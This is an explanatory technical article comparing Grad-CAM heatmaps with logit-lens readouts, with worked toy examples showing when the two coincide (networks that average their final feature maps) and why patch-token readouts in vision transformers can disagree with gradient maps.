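# Do Grad-CAM saliency maps and logit-lens readouts agree about what a neural network relies on?

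## What the two tools show and what relying on something means

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) and the logit lens are methods for inspecting how a trained neural network gets from an input to an output. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap over an image, marking the regions to which the score of one class is sensitive. Researchers apply it mostly to convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. The logit lens works on transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. It converts the network's intermediate vectors into class or word scores. Neither method requires further training, and people use both to learn what a network relied on.

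Suppose two image classifiers, one convolutional and one a transformer, both label the same photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog". Grad-CAM, applied to the first, might return a heatmap that is strongest over the dog's head and fades along its back. The logit lens, applied to the second, returns a table that ranks the classes for each layer of the network and each small square of the photograph. "Dog" might rank first on the dog's squares from the middle layers onward, and on some squares of lawn as well. It is not obvious how to compare this table with a heatmap, or what either has to do with reliance.

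### Inside the two networks

A classifier's last step produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The gradient of the "dog" logit with respect to earlier numbers in the network gives, for each of those numbers, the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly. It describes the network's behaviour only very close to the given input.

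A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one pattern, and the grid of its responses at each location is a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so the last maps tend to respond to whole parts of objects while still showing roughly where those parts are. In VGG-16, a widely studied convolutional network, the last maps are 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM multiplies each of these maps by the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to the map, averaged over its cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* with a picture of a dog and a cat. The heatmap for "boxer" fell on the dog and the heatmap for "tiger cat" fell on the cat.

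The user picks the class that a Grad-CAM heatmap explains, and it may not be the class the network predicted. Selvaraju and colleagues altered an image imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" a probability near zero. The "boxer" heatmap still highlighted the dog. They reasonably count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible-looking dog heatmap doesn't show that the network answered "dog".

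A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The positions in the resulting sequence are called patch tokens. Many vision transformers add a class token, whose vector starts out the same for every image. Each layer moves information between positions by an operation called attention and adds its results to the vectors already there. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. At the end, the network multiplies the class token's vector by the output matrix, which has one row per class, to get the logits.

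The logit lens performs this last multiplication at an earlier layer or on another token. This is possible because the vectors have the same length at every layer and position. The result may not be meaningful, however, because training only ever applied the output matrix to the class token after the last layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) tested this on seven vision transformers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. In the last layer, the correct class ranked first at 52% to 90% of patch tokens, depending on the model, far above chance.

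In a language model, each row of the output matrix stands for a word or piece of a word. The 2019 model GPT-2 has about 50,000 such rows. A readout shows candidates for the *next* word, so the readout at "dog" might well be "barked". Vision-language models (VLMs) take image patches and text in one sequence and have the same kind of output matrix, so a readout at a patch token is also a word.

Grad-CAM builds on the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (preprint 2015, conference paper 2016). CAM works only on networks whose final layers have a particular, simple structure. Grad-CAM, released as a preprint in 2016 and published as a conference paper in 2017, removed that restriction. The logit lens was introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist.

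### Three things "relies on" can mean

The statement that a classifier relies on the lawn to recognise the dog can mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

One is that information about the lawn is encoded in the network's internal state, meaning that some procedure can recover it from there. The logit lens tests a narrow version of this because the only procedure it tries is the network's own output matrix. It can miss information that other procedures recover, as Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) found in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* with a photograph much like the one above. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, through a small trained adapter, and compared the scores of the words "dog" and "grass" at each patch token. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere in the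 early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only around the middle of the network. They then used a Jacobian lens, which approximates the skipped layers by their average first-order effect instead of ignoring them. With this lens, "dog" scored higher on the dog's patches by layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the lawn. A simple classifier trained on the adapter's output could tell object patches from background patches almost perfectly, even before the language model had processed them.

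A class missing from a logit-lens readout may still be present in the state, in a form that the output matrix does not decode. According to the original blog post, the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

The second claim is that the output is locally sensitive to the lawn, meaning that a slight change to those pixels, or to the features computed from them, would change the "dog" logit. According to *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), a feature is irrelevant in this sense exactly when the derivative of the output with respect to it is zero at the given input. The paper distinguishes two stricter conditions: the output does not change with the feature anywhere in some neighbourhood of the input, or it does not depend on the feature for any input. For a smooth function, each stricter condition implies the looser ones, but the converse does not hold. A network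 can therefore have a zero gradient for a feature on one photograph and still depend heavily on that feature for other inputs.

Grad-CAM fits this second claim, but imperfectly. It takes gradients at the last feature maps rather than at the pixels, averages each map's gradients over the whole grid, and multiplies that average by how strongly the map responded at each location. A cell can therefore score low because the relevant filters did not respond there, whatever the gradient at that cell.

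The third claim is about removal. The network relied on the lawn if replacing the lawn with something uninformative lowers the "dog" logit. Tests of removal and sensitivity can give different answers in either direction, as two toy scores with a single input *x* show. First, let the score be *x* or 1, whichever is smaller, and let *x* be 3. The slope is zero, but setting *x* to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Now let the score be *x*(2 − *x*) and let *x* be 2. The slope is −2, but setting *x* to 0 leaves the score at 0.

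The third sense, removal, matches the concern that usually prompts the question. People ask whether a classifier relies on the lawn because they want to know how it will label a dog standing on snow. From here on, "relied on" has only this third meaning.

Surveys of the field also distinguish observing a network from intervening on it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes the visualisation of activations and gradients as observation, and methods that alter the network or its input as intervention. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the logit lens as a passive diagnostic, in contrast to methods that perturb the model's states. Grad-CAM and the logit lens are both observational, so a claim about reliance based on either one is a prediction of what an intervention would show, until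 someone runs that intervention. The prediction may be correct, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) points out that the lens can show that a variable is readable at a layer without showing that the model's output depends on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a vision transformer whose last-layer patch tokens encode the right answer but play no part in producing it.

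Ablation, the general name for such removals, has its own difficulties because something has to replace what was removed. Covering the lawn with a grey rectangle makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the logit may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing grass. Blurring the lawn, or covering it with a piece of another photograph, could give a different result. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution methods, treats ablation as the ground truth for checking other methods but also lists unnatural inputs among ablation's defects.

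Experimenters face the same choice inside a network, where they usually replace a neuron's value with zero or with its average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two replacements on sets of neurons that attribution methods identified as important for language models' tasks. For one selection method, the mean necessity score was 0.49 with either replacement. For another, the scores in two Llama-3.2-3B models were 0.49 and 0.48 with zeros but only 0.36 and 0.39 with averages. The study's general conclusions held either way, but using averages instead of zeros lowered the measured necessity in one of those models by about a quarter.

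Redundancy is a further complication. If the dog's head and body are each enough for the label, covering either one changes little, which could be misread as showing that the network relies on neither. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that ablation can show that a feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but on other inputs another feature might compensate. A claim of reliance is complete only when it names the part, the replacement and the measured output, as in "replacing the lawn with its average colour lowers the 'dog' logit by two".

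### Putting the outputs side by side

Grad-CAM gives one number per cell for a single class. The logit lens gives a score for every combination of layer, token and class, and the token determines how much of this output can be compared with a heatmap.

The most common readout in image classifiers follows the class token through the layers. It might show "dog" rising from 300th place in layer 3 to first place in layer 9. This curve has no spatial dimension, so it can't be compared with a heatmap on where anything is. The same is true of a readout at a VLM's last text position, where the model produces the first word of its answer. A readout at the patch tokens does have a spatial layout, because for a given layer and class, each patch gets one score, and the scores form a grid. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, the same size as VGG-16's last feature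 maps. When the grids differ in size, one can stretch both maps to the size of the image.

Several remaining choices affect the result. Vilas and colleagues rank the correct class among all classes at each patch, whereas Lee and colleagues record only which of two words scores higher, so their map can change with the comparison word. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, while a logit-lens map keeps them. The choice of layer also matters, as the example of the dog on the grass shows.

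A patch token also carries information from other patches, because attention moves information between positions from the first layer onward. A token on the lawn may therefore read out as "dog" because of the dog next to it. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patch tokens in one of their models, the share of patch tokens with the correct class on top fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. A map of patch readouts shows where in the token grid a class is readable, which is not necessarily where the evidence for it was in the photograph.

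Two measures of agreement recur in this literature. Rank correlation orders the cells of each map from highest to lowest value and measures how well the two orders match, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for reversed. Overlap of top regions takes the highest-valued cells of each map, such as the top tenth, and divides the number of cells in both selections by the number in at least one. On a 14-by-14 grid, two selections of 20 cells that share 10 have an overlap of one third, while two random selections would share about two cells and have an overlap of roughly 0.05. A pair of maps can score high on one measure and low on the other because rank correlation gives the order of the low-valued background cells as much weight as the order of the high-valued ones, whereas overlap excludes everything below the cut-off.

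In an early example of the first measure, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting removal maps with several kinds of saliency map. Grad-CAM had an average rank correlation of 0.254 with the removal maps, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than its predecessors, and on this measure it was, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation. Raskutti and colleagues would not consider the gap a fault in either map, because they think one should benchmark methods against each other only if they target the same notion of relevance, and sensitivity and removal are different notions. That is a reasonable defence of Grad-CAM as a measure of sensitivity, but it does little to help someone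 who looked at the heatmap to find out whether the classifier would still recognise the dog without the lawn.

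## Grad-CAM, and the network in which it equals a lens readout

Grad-CAM uses gradients and the logit lens uses output weights, but in one common kind of convolutional network they produce the same map, up to a constant factor and the treatment of negative values. This kind of network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, then computes each class logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Standard image classifiers such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this form, but VGG-16 does not.

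### The steps of Grad-CAM

The user picks a class and a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Let Aₖ(i) be the value of feature map k at position i, let Z be the number of positions, and let y be the class logit. The weight of each feature map is its averaged gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

The heatmap is the sum of the weighted maps with negative values set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

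G(i) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i) )

Finally, the software rescales the result to the range 0 to 1, stretches it to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located the object progressively worse when computed from earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The output y can be any number that the network computes differentiably from the feature maps, not just a class logit, so they also used the method to explain image captions and answers to questions about pictures.

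Their evidence that the maps help people came from two studies of Guided Grad-CAM with online workers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by a finer-grained gradient image from guided backpropagation. In the first study, 43 workers had to tell which of two object categories a visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. In the second, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour VGG-16, ratings averaged 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Both studies tested what people could infer from the visualisations, and a map could do well on both without marking what the network relied on.

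### Averaging, then one layer of weights

To give networks such as VGG and AlexNet the structure that CAM requires, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers at the end (layers in which every output depends on every input) with an average over positions followed by a single layer of class weights. After retraining, most of the networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Grad-CAM avoids this retraining.

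In a network of this form, let wₖ be the weight that connects feature map k to the class, and let b be the class's bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the image. The logit is

y = Σₖ wₖ [ (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i) ] + b

Changing the order of the two sums gives

y = (1/Z) Σᵢ M(i) + b, where M(i) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i)

M is the CAM. It is also a logit lens applied position by position. The network's state at position i is the list of values that the feature maps take there, and M(i) is the score that results from applying the output weights to that list, as if it were the average the weights normally receive. The readouts average exactly to the logit, apart from the bias. (Zhou and colleagues pooled by summing instead of averaging, so in their notation the values of the map add up to the logit.)

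Grad-CAM follows from the same formula. Each Aₖ(i) enters the logit with the coefficient wₖ/Z, so the gradient for map k is wₖ/Z at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, which means that αₖ = wₖ/Z and

G(i) = ReLU( M(i)/Z )

Rescaling the heatmap then removes the factor 1/Z. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero when they trained their networks. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, observe that the map didn't require this, because the gradient of a constant is zero. A lens that includes the bias adds the same amount to every position, which preserves their order but may change the sign of a value near zero.

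Two feature maps, or channels, on a two-by-two grid of positions can illustrate all of this. Suppose the "dog" weights are 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Dog" readout | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

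The channels average 1 and 0.75, so the logit is 2 × 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. The four readouts also average 1.25. The gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 at every position of channel 1 and −1/4 = −0.25 at every position of channel 2. Applying these weights to the channel values gives the Grad-CAM columns.

As with readouts in a transformer, training never applied the output weights to these states. Here it applied them only to averages of the states, but the difference matters less because the operations after this layer are linear. The top-left position has a readout of 6, so it contributes 6/4 = 1.5 to the logit. Setting both of its channels to zero lowers the logit by the same amount, from 1.25 to −0.25. For this layer and this kind of removal, encoding, sensitivity and reliance give the same map.

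This agreement depends on replacing the removed features with zeros. If the experimenter instead replaces a position's features with the average over the grid, the logit changes by (1.25 − readout)/4. For the bottom-left position, the logit rises slightly, even though Grad-CAM marks that position as evidence for "dog". Removing features from a late layer also differs from removing grass from a photograph, because each position in the last feature maps responds to a large area of the image, so changing one patch of pixels can alter many positions at once.

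The equality also requires Grad-CAM to use the layer that the network averages. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that this is usually not the last convolutional layer, because a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the convolution and the averaging. During backpropagation, the ReLU sets the gradient to zero wherever it blocked the signal, so the gradient is no longer the same at every position. Grad-CAM can therefore give different heatmaps for the same network depending on whether it uses the last convolution or the last layer before averaging. The latter also works for Swin Transformers, a family of vision transformers that average their patch tokens instead of using a class token, so the equality isn't restricted to convolutional networks.

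### What ReLU hides

In the Grad-CAM column of the table, the top-right and bottom-right positions are both 0, so a heatmap shows both as blank. The lens map distinguishes the top right, where the network's features count against "dog", from the bottom right, where there are no features.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the evidence in favour of the class, and because negative regions probably belong to other objects. It also improved their results at locating objects. When they drew a box around the highlighted region on ImageNet photographs, the box or the predicted class was wrong for 59.65% of images with the ReLU and for 74.98% without it. That is a good reason to use the ReLU for locating the dog, but a user who wants to know how the network arrived at its logit loses part of the calculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature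 Attribution in Explainable AI*, list completeness among the properties researchers want from an attribution method, meaning that the attributions should add up to the score or to its difference from a baseline. In the example, the Grad-CAM values add up to the logit, 1.25, before the ReLU and to 1.75 after it.

The negative values that the ReLU removes are easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient to produce what they call counterfactual explanations, which highlight regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. Here that map would be 0.5 at the top right and zero elsewhere. Another option is to skip the ReLU. In the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam*, a user had obtained an all-zero heatmap, and a reply named mostly negative gradients as a possible cause and mentioned that the Captum library makes the ReLU optional. The toy network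 also produces an all-zero map for a class with weights −1 and −1. The readouts for that class are −3, −2, −2 and 0, so three of the four positions affect its logit, but the ReLU removes all three from the map.

The position of the ReLU also matters. LayerCAM, a later variant, applies a ReLU to the gradients before summing the channels. In the example, this removes channel 2, so nothing at the bottom left counts against "dog" and the value there doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) makes the general point that LayerCAM can differ from Grad-CAM even when the network averages its last feature maps. Cai argues for a single ReLU outside the sum, as in Grad-CAM, and regards LayerCAM and similar methods as better at finding the foreground than at explaining a prediction.

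Rescaling also hides how large the heatmap's original values were. If both "dog" weights were a hundred times smaller, the logit would be 0.0125 but the coloured heatmap would look the same. Users therefore can't compare heatmaps for two classes by brightness unless they keep the original scale.

### What a softmax does to the map

People often read a logit lens as probabilities or ranks, which compare classes with each other. Suppose that the toy network has a second class, "cat", with weights 3 and −3. Its readouts are 9, −6, 0 and 0, and its logit is 0.75, so the network still answers "dog". Applying a softmax across the two classes at each position gives the following probabilities of "dog":

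| Position | "Dog" readout | "Cat" readout | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Top right | −2 | −6 | 0.98 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The top-left position ranks first in the logit map and last in the probability map, and the top-right position does the reverse. The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.8, although both come from the same four vectors and the same weights. The features at the top left raise the "dog" logit more than any others, but they raise the "cat" logit even more. A logit map shows where the "dog" score came from, while a probability map comes closer to showing why the network ranks "dog" above "cat". This difference may explain why a Grad-CAM heatmap disagrees with a lens map of probabilities or ranks.

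Grad-CAM can also explain a probability, if one takes the gradient of the softmax output instead of the logit. Cai proves that, before ReLU, the result is a weighted combination of differences between ordinary Grad-CAM maps:

E(probability of c) = p(c) Σₖ p(k) [ E(c) − E(k) ]

In this formula, k runs over the classes, p is the probability the network gives a class for the whole image, and E(c) is the ordinary map for class c. In the example, p is 0.62 for "dog" and 0.38 for "cat". The new Grad-CAM map is about 0.24 at the top right, 0.06 at the bottom left and blank elsewhere, so its brightest position was blank in the ordinary heatmap.

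Subtracting the other classes can be useful. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that Grad-CAM on the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog, while Grad-CAM on the probability did not. But as p(c) approaches 1, every other p(k) approaches 0 and the whole map fades. ResNet-18 gave one picture of an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to show the animal. Cai proposes applying Grad-CAM to the sum of the logit and the log probability, which keeps some of the contrast between classes and prevents the map from vanishing.

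### Where the equality breaks

VGG-16 passes its last feature maps to several fully connected layers without first averaging each map into one number, so it can treat the same feature differently at different positions. For example, if one feature map has the value 2 at both of two positions, and the gradient is 1 at the first and −1 at the second, the average gradient is 0 and Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 2 and −2. If a single fully connected layer follows, these are the contributions to the logit, and they cancel. If the second value were 0 instead of 2, the logit would rise by 2, but the Grad-CAM map would still be blank.

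Averaging can also make Grad-CAM highlight positions that don't affect the logit. If the gradients at two positions are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and Grad-CAM assigns the value 1 to both positions, although only the first affects the logit.

The missing average over positions causes this more than the number of layers at the end does. If a network averages its feature maps before applying further layers, the gradient of each map is the same at every position, whatever those layers do, so averaging the gradient loses nothing. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses this for a network whose final linear layer feeds a tanh, which maps numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The tanh multiplies the whole map by one constant, which rescaling removes. But with several nonlinear layers after the average, the weights in Grad-CAM are local slopes, and running those layers separately at each position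 would no longer give readouts that average to the logit. Grad-CAM would then match its unaveraged version, but neither would equal the lens.

Gradients at earlier convolutional layers generally vary from position to position, because more convolutions and ReLUs lie between those layers and the output. The lens often cannot be computed there, because vectors do not keep the same length from layer to layer as they do in a transformer. In ResNet-50, for example, the output weights take 2,048 channels, but the stage before the last has 1,024. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a related effect in a 200-layer ResNet, where Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more between layers with different output dimensions.

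### HiResCAM and the case against averaging

Draelos and Carin propose to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i) = ReLU( Σₖ Aₖ(i) ∂y/∂Aₖ(i) )

Draelos and Carin's main argument is a proof for networks that end in one fully connected layer. The logit of such a network is the bias plus the sum of each activation times its weight. The gradient with respect to an activation is its weight, so HiResCAM before ReLU groups the terms of that sum by position. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with their average over positions, so its values are no longer terms of the logit. When the network averages its feature maps before the final layer, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM coincide. With two or more fully connected layers after the last convolution, they offer no guarantee for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM.

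Comparing the methods required building variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because its map had already been proven to equal the true contributions. The experiment therefore measures how far Grad-CAM deviates but adds no evidence for HiResCAM.

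Forty-two online workers then compared the two heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers rated the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger and 14% chose HiResCAM's, while for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn object outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet variant). Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. This spreading was a drawback in chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

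Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the claim on a variant of VGG-16 in which the lowest 24% of the image could not affect the output. They ensured this by training the network with all weights from the bottom nine of the 14 rows of the last feature maps fixed at zero. It still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. They then ran it on two sets of 100 images. Each image had one animal in the lowest 24% and another of the same species above it.

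Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animal to some extent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the heatmap's strength (the square root of its summed squares) in the invisible part as a percentage of its total strength. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other, where a perfectly even heatmap would score about 49%. HiResCAM scored 0.0% on both, but it left the lowest 61% of the image blank. This included the strip between the two boundaries, about 37% of the image, which HiResCAM could never highlight even though it could influence the output through feature-map positions further up. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the last feature maps, not to the pixels they cover when the maps are stretched over the photograph.

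Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that if a small network with random weights has more than 20 filters and cannot use the lower half of its input, its Grad-CAM values in that half are positive on average. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The random weights make negative and positive values equally likely before the ReLU, and the average is positive because the ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

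Cai defends both methods using the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players according to what each adds, averaged over all orders in which they could join. Cai treats the positions of the feature maps as players and the network's score as the payoff. If the score is replaced by its linear approximation at the given image, each position adds the same amount regardless of when it joins, so its Shapley value is its HiResCAM value before ReLU. Grad-CAM matches the Shapley value only when the network averages its maps, but Cai argues that it keeps more of the spatial pattern of the activations, which are more dependable than gradients because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero. This defence may be fair for VGG-16, but it does not apply to networks with a single fully connected layer, where the gradients are fixed weights and contain no noise.

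Cai's measurements on VGG-16 are also inconclusive. When the network was given only the highlighted parts of each image, its confidence fell by an average of 22.67% with Grad-CAM and 25.07% with HiResCAM. The smaller drop favours Grad-CAM, but its maps were also larger, and Cai warns that a map covering almost the whole image can score nearly perfectly on this measure. On a combined score that penalises large maps, HiResCAM scored higher, 78.39 to 78.14.

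Newer work builds on HiResCAM. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) combines position-specific weights from several layers and credits this with better localisation of small objects. But it is easy to overlook the condition under which HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports strikingly similar maps from the two methods for MobileNetV2, and attributes this to the small size of the last feature maps, 7 by 7 positions. MobileNetV2 normally averages those feature maps before classifying. If it did so here, Draelos and Carin's proof implies that the two methods' maps would be identical on a grid of any size, and the similarity is no evidence that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is harmless in other networks.

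## The logit lens, and why it departs from gradient maps in a transformer

In a network that averages its last feature maps, the lens readout at a position equals that position's contribution to the logit, up to a constant factor. A classifier that computes its logits from a class token doesn't average its patch tokens this way, so a patch token can decode strongly to "dog" and still have no effect on the "dog" logit, or even lower it. A lens map and a gradient map of the same photograph can therefore disagree completely even when both calculations are correct.

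### From a state to a ranking

To apply the lens at layer l and position p, one runs the network on the input and stores the residual stream at that point, a vector h(l, p). One then applies the network's final normalisation to this vector and multiplies the result by the output matrix U:

z = U norm( h(l, p) )

The vector z has one entry per class or word. Sorting the entries gives a ranking, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Covering every layer and position takes little compute, because the network processes the input only once. At the last layer, and at the position that gives the network's answer, the logit lens applies the network's own final steps, so its readout equals the network's output.

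The normalisation has little effect on the ranking of classes at one position but a large effect on maps. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned constant. If those constants are 1, the states (4, 0) and (1, 0) both become (1.41, 0). A class with weights (1, 0) then scores 1.41 at both positions, whereas without the normalisation it scores 4 and 1. Two lens maps of the same photograph can therefore differ solely because one was computed without the normalisation.

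### One formula for three methods

Suppose the network reads its logit for one class from position q after the last layer, L. With the normalisation set aside, the logit is w · h(L, q), where w is the row of the output matrix for that class. The Jacobian J(p→q) is the matrix of first-order effects of h(l, p) on h(L, q): each entry gives the rate at which one component of the final state changes with one component of the earlier state. By the chain rule, the gradient of the logit with respect to h(l, p) is w J(p→q). Multiplying each component of this gradient by the matching component of the state, and adding up the products, gives

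s = w J(p→q) h(l, p)

This is gradient times activation, the quantity that HiResCAM computes at each cell of a feature map before its ReLU. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens have the same form but use different matrices.

| Method | Matrix between the output weights and the state |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged |
| Gradient times activation | The Jacobian for this input, from the state's position to the position of the answer |
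| Jacobian lens | An average Jacobian over many prompts and positions |

If every layer after l were linear and added no constants, gradient times activation would be the exact contribution of position p, and the contributions of all positions would add up to the logit. Transformers are nonlinear, so the Jacobian changes with the state. A linear approximation also has a constant part, which all three methods leave out, so a later layer that added 5 to the "dog" logit for every input would contribute nothing to s.

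The final normalisation isn't linear either. The two lenses apply it unchanged, after the matrix. With RMSNorm, this multiplies all the scores at one position by the same positive number, once the learned constants are absorbed into the output weights. Multiplying a state by a positive number doesn't change RMSNorm's output, so it doesn't change the logits either. Gradient times activation measures how fast a logit changes as the state is scaled up, so at the state that enters the final normalisation it is zero for every class, even when the network gives one class a high probability. A useful map requires taking the gradient after the normalisation or treating the scaling factor as a constant. The formula above does the latter.

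### What the lens leaves out at a patch

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the residual stream, so the final state of the class token, at position q, is

h(L, q) = h(l, q) + everything the later layers add at q

Because of the first term, the Jacobian with respect to the class token's own earlier state is the identity plus corrections. The corrections may be small in the last few layers, so the identity is a reasonable approximation there.

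The formula contains no term h(l, p) for a patch p. A patch can influence the final class token only through attention in later layers, so J(p→q) has no identity part and would be zero if those layers did nothing. The lens still uses the identity at a patch, which amounts to assuming that the later layers do nothing and that the network reads its answer from that patch. The second assumption is more drastic, because the first alone would give every patch a score of zero.

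Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, put the omission of the later layers into precise terms. They start from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus corrections for its slope, its curvature and so on. A jet is an expansion of this kind, cut off after a fixed number of corrections. The function they expand is the decoder, Dec(h) = U norm(h), around the intermediate state, and they evaluate the expansion at the final state of the same position:

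Dec(h(L)) = Dec(h(l)) + Dec′(h(l)) (h(L) − h(l)) + …

Dec′ is the decoder's Jacobian, and h(L) − h(l) is the sum of everything the later layers add. The logit lens keeps only the first term and omits the remainder, which need not be small. Chen and colleagues describe their expansions as ways of rewriting the network's computation, not as approximations with a guaranteed error bound. Choosing a different starting point gives a different expansion of the same network.

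Keeping the second term as well gives what they call a first-order jet lens. Over 100 sentences, its logits were more similar to the model's real logits than the logit lens's were, which they take as a sign that it may be more faithful. But some of this improvement is built in, because the second term contains the final state. If the decoder had no normalisation, the first-order lens would return the model's exact logits from every layer, including the first, and we could learn nothing about a layer from it.

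The omitted layers can matter a great deal even at the answer's position. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) show that the logit lens gives the input token a very high probability at many layers of two small language models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M.

The Taylor expansion does not justify the change of position. At a patch, it relates the lens readout to Dec(h(L, p)), the readout of that patch after the last layer. A language model uses the equivalent readout at a text position to predict the next word, but a classifier with a class token never computes Dec(h(L, p)) for a patch.

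### A patch that decodes to "dog" and has no effect

Suppose that, after the last layer of such a classifier, the class token's state is (1, 0), one patch's state is (4, 0), and the "dog" weights are (1, 0). Without normalisation, the network's "dog" logit is 1 and the lens readout at the patch is 4. The patch can no longer affect the class token, so changing the patch's state to (400, 0) or (0, 0) leaves the logit at 1, and the gradient at the patch is zero. With RMSNorm, the logit and the patch readout would both be 1.41, but the gradient at the patch would still be zero.

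The same holds for every patch of every photograph, so a gradient map at this layer is always blank. The blank map correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on these final patch states. This can happen in real networks, as in Huang and Chang's vision transformer, whose last patch tokens encoded the right answer without helping to produce it. But a blank map doesn't mean the photograph's patches were irrelevant, because attention may have copied information from them to the class token earlier.

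An example using the states that enter the last attention layer shows this. Suppose the class token is still at (0, 0) there, and attention adds to it a weighted average of the states of three patches, A, B and C, with weights 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The last column of the table gives gradient times activation with the attention weights held fixed.

| Patch | State | Lens readout | Attention weight | Gradient times activation |
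|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | (8, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The class token ends at (1, 0), as before, and the whole logit comes from patch A. Only the last column shows this, and its values add up to the logit. The lens ranks C first although the class token takes nothing from it, and a map of the attention weights ranks B first although B has no information to contribute. The lens at the class token reads 0 before this layer and 1 after it, which correctly shows when "dog" appears but not which patch it came from.

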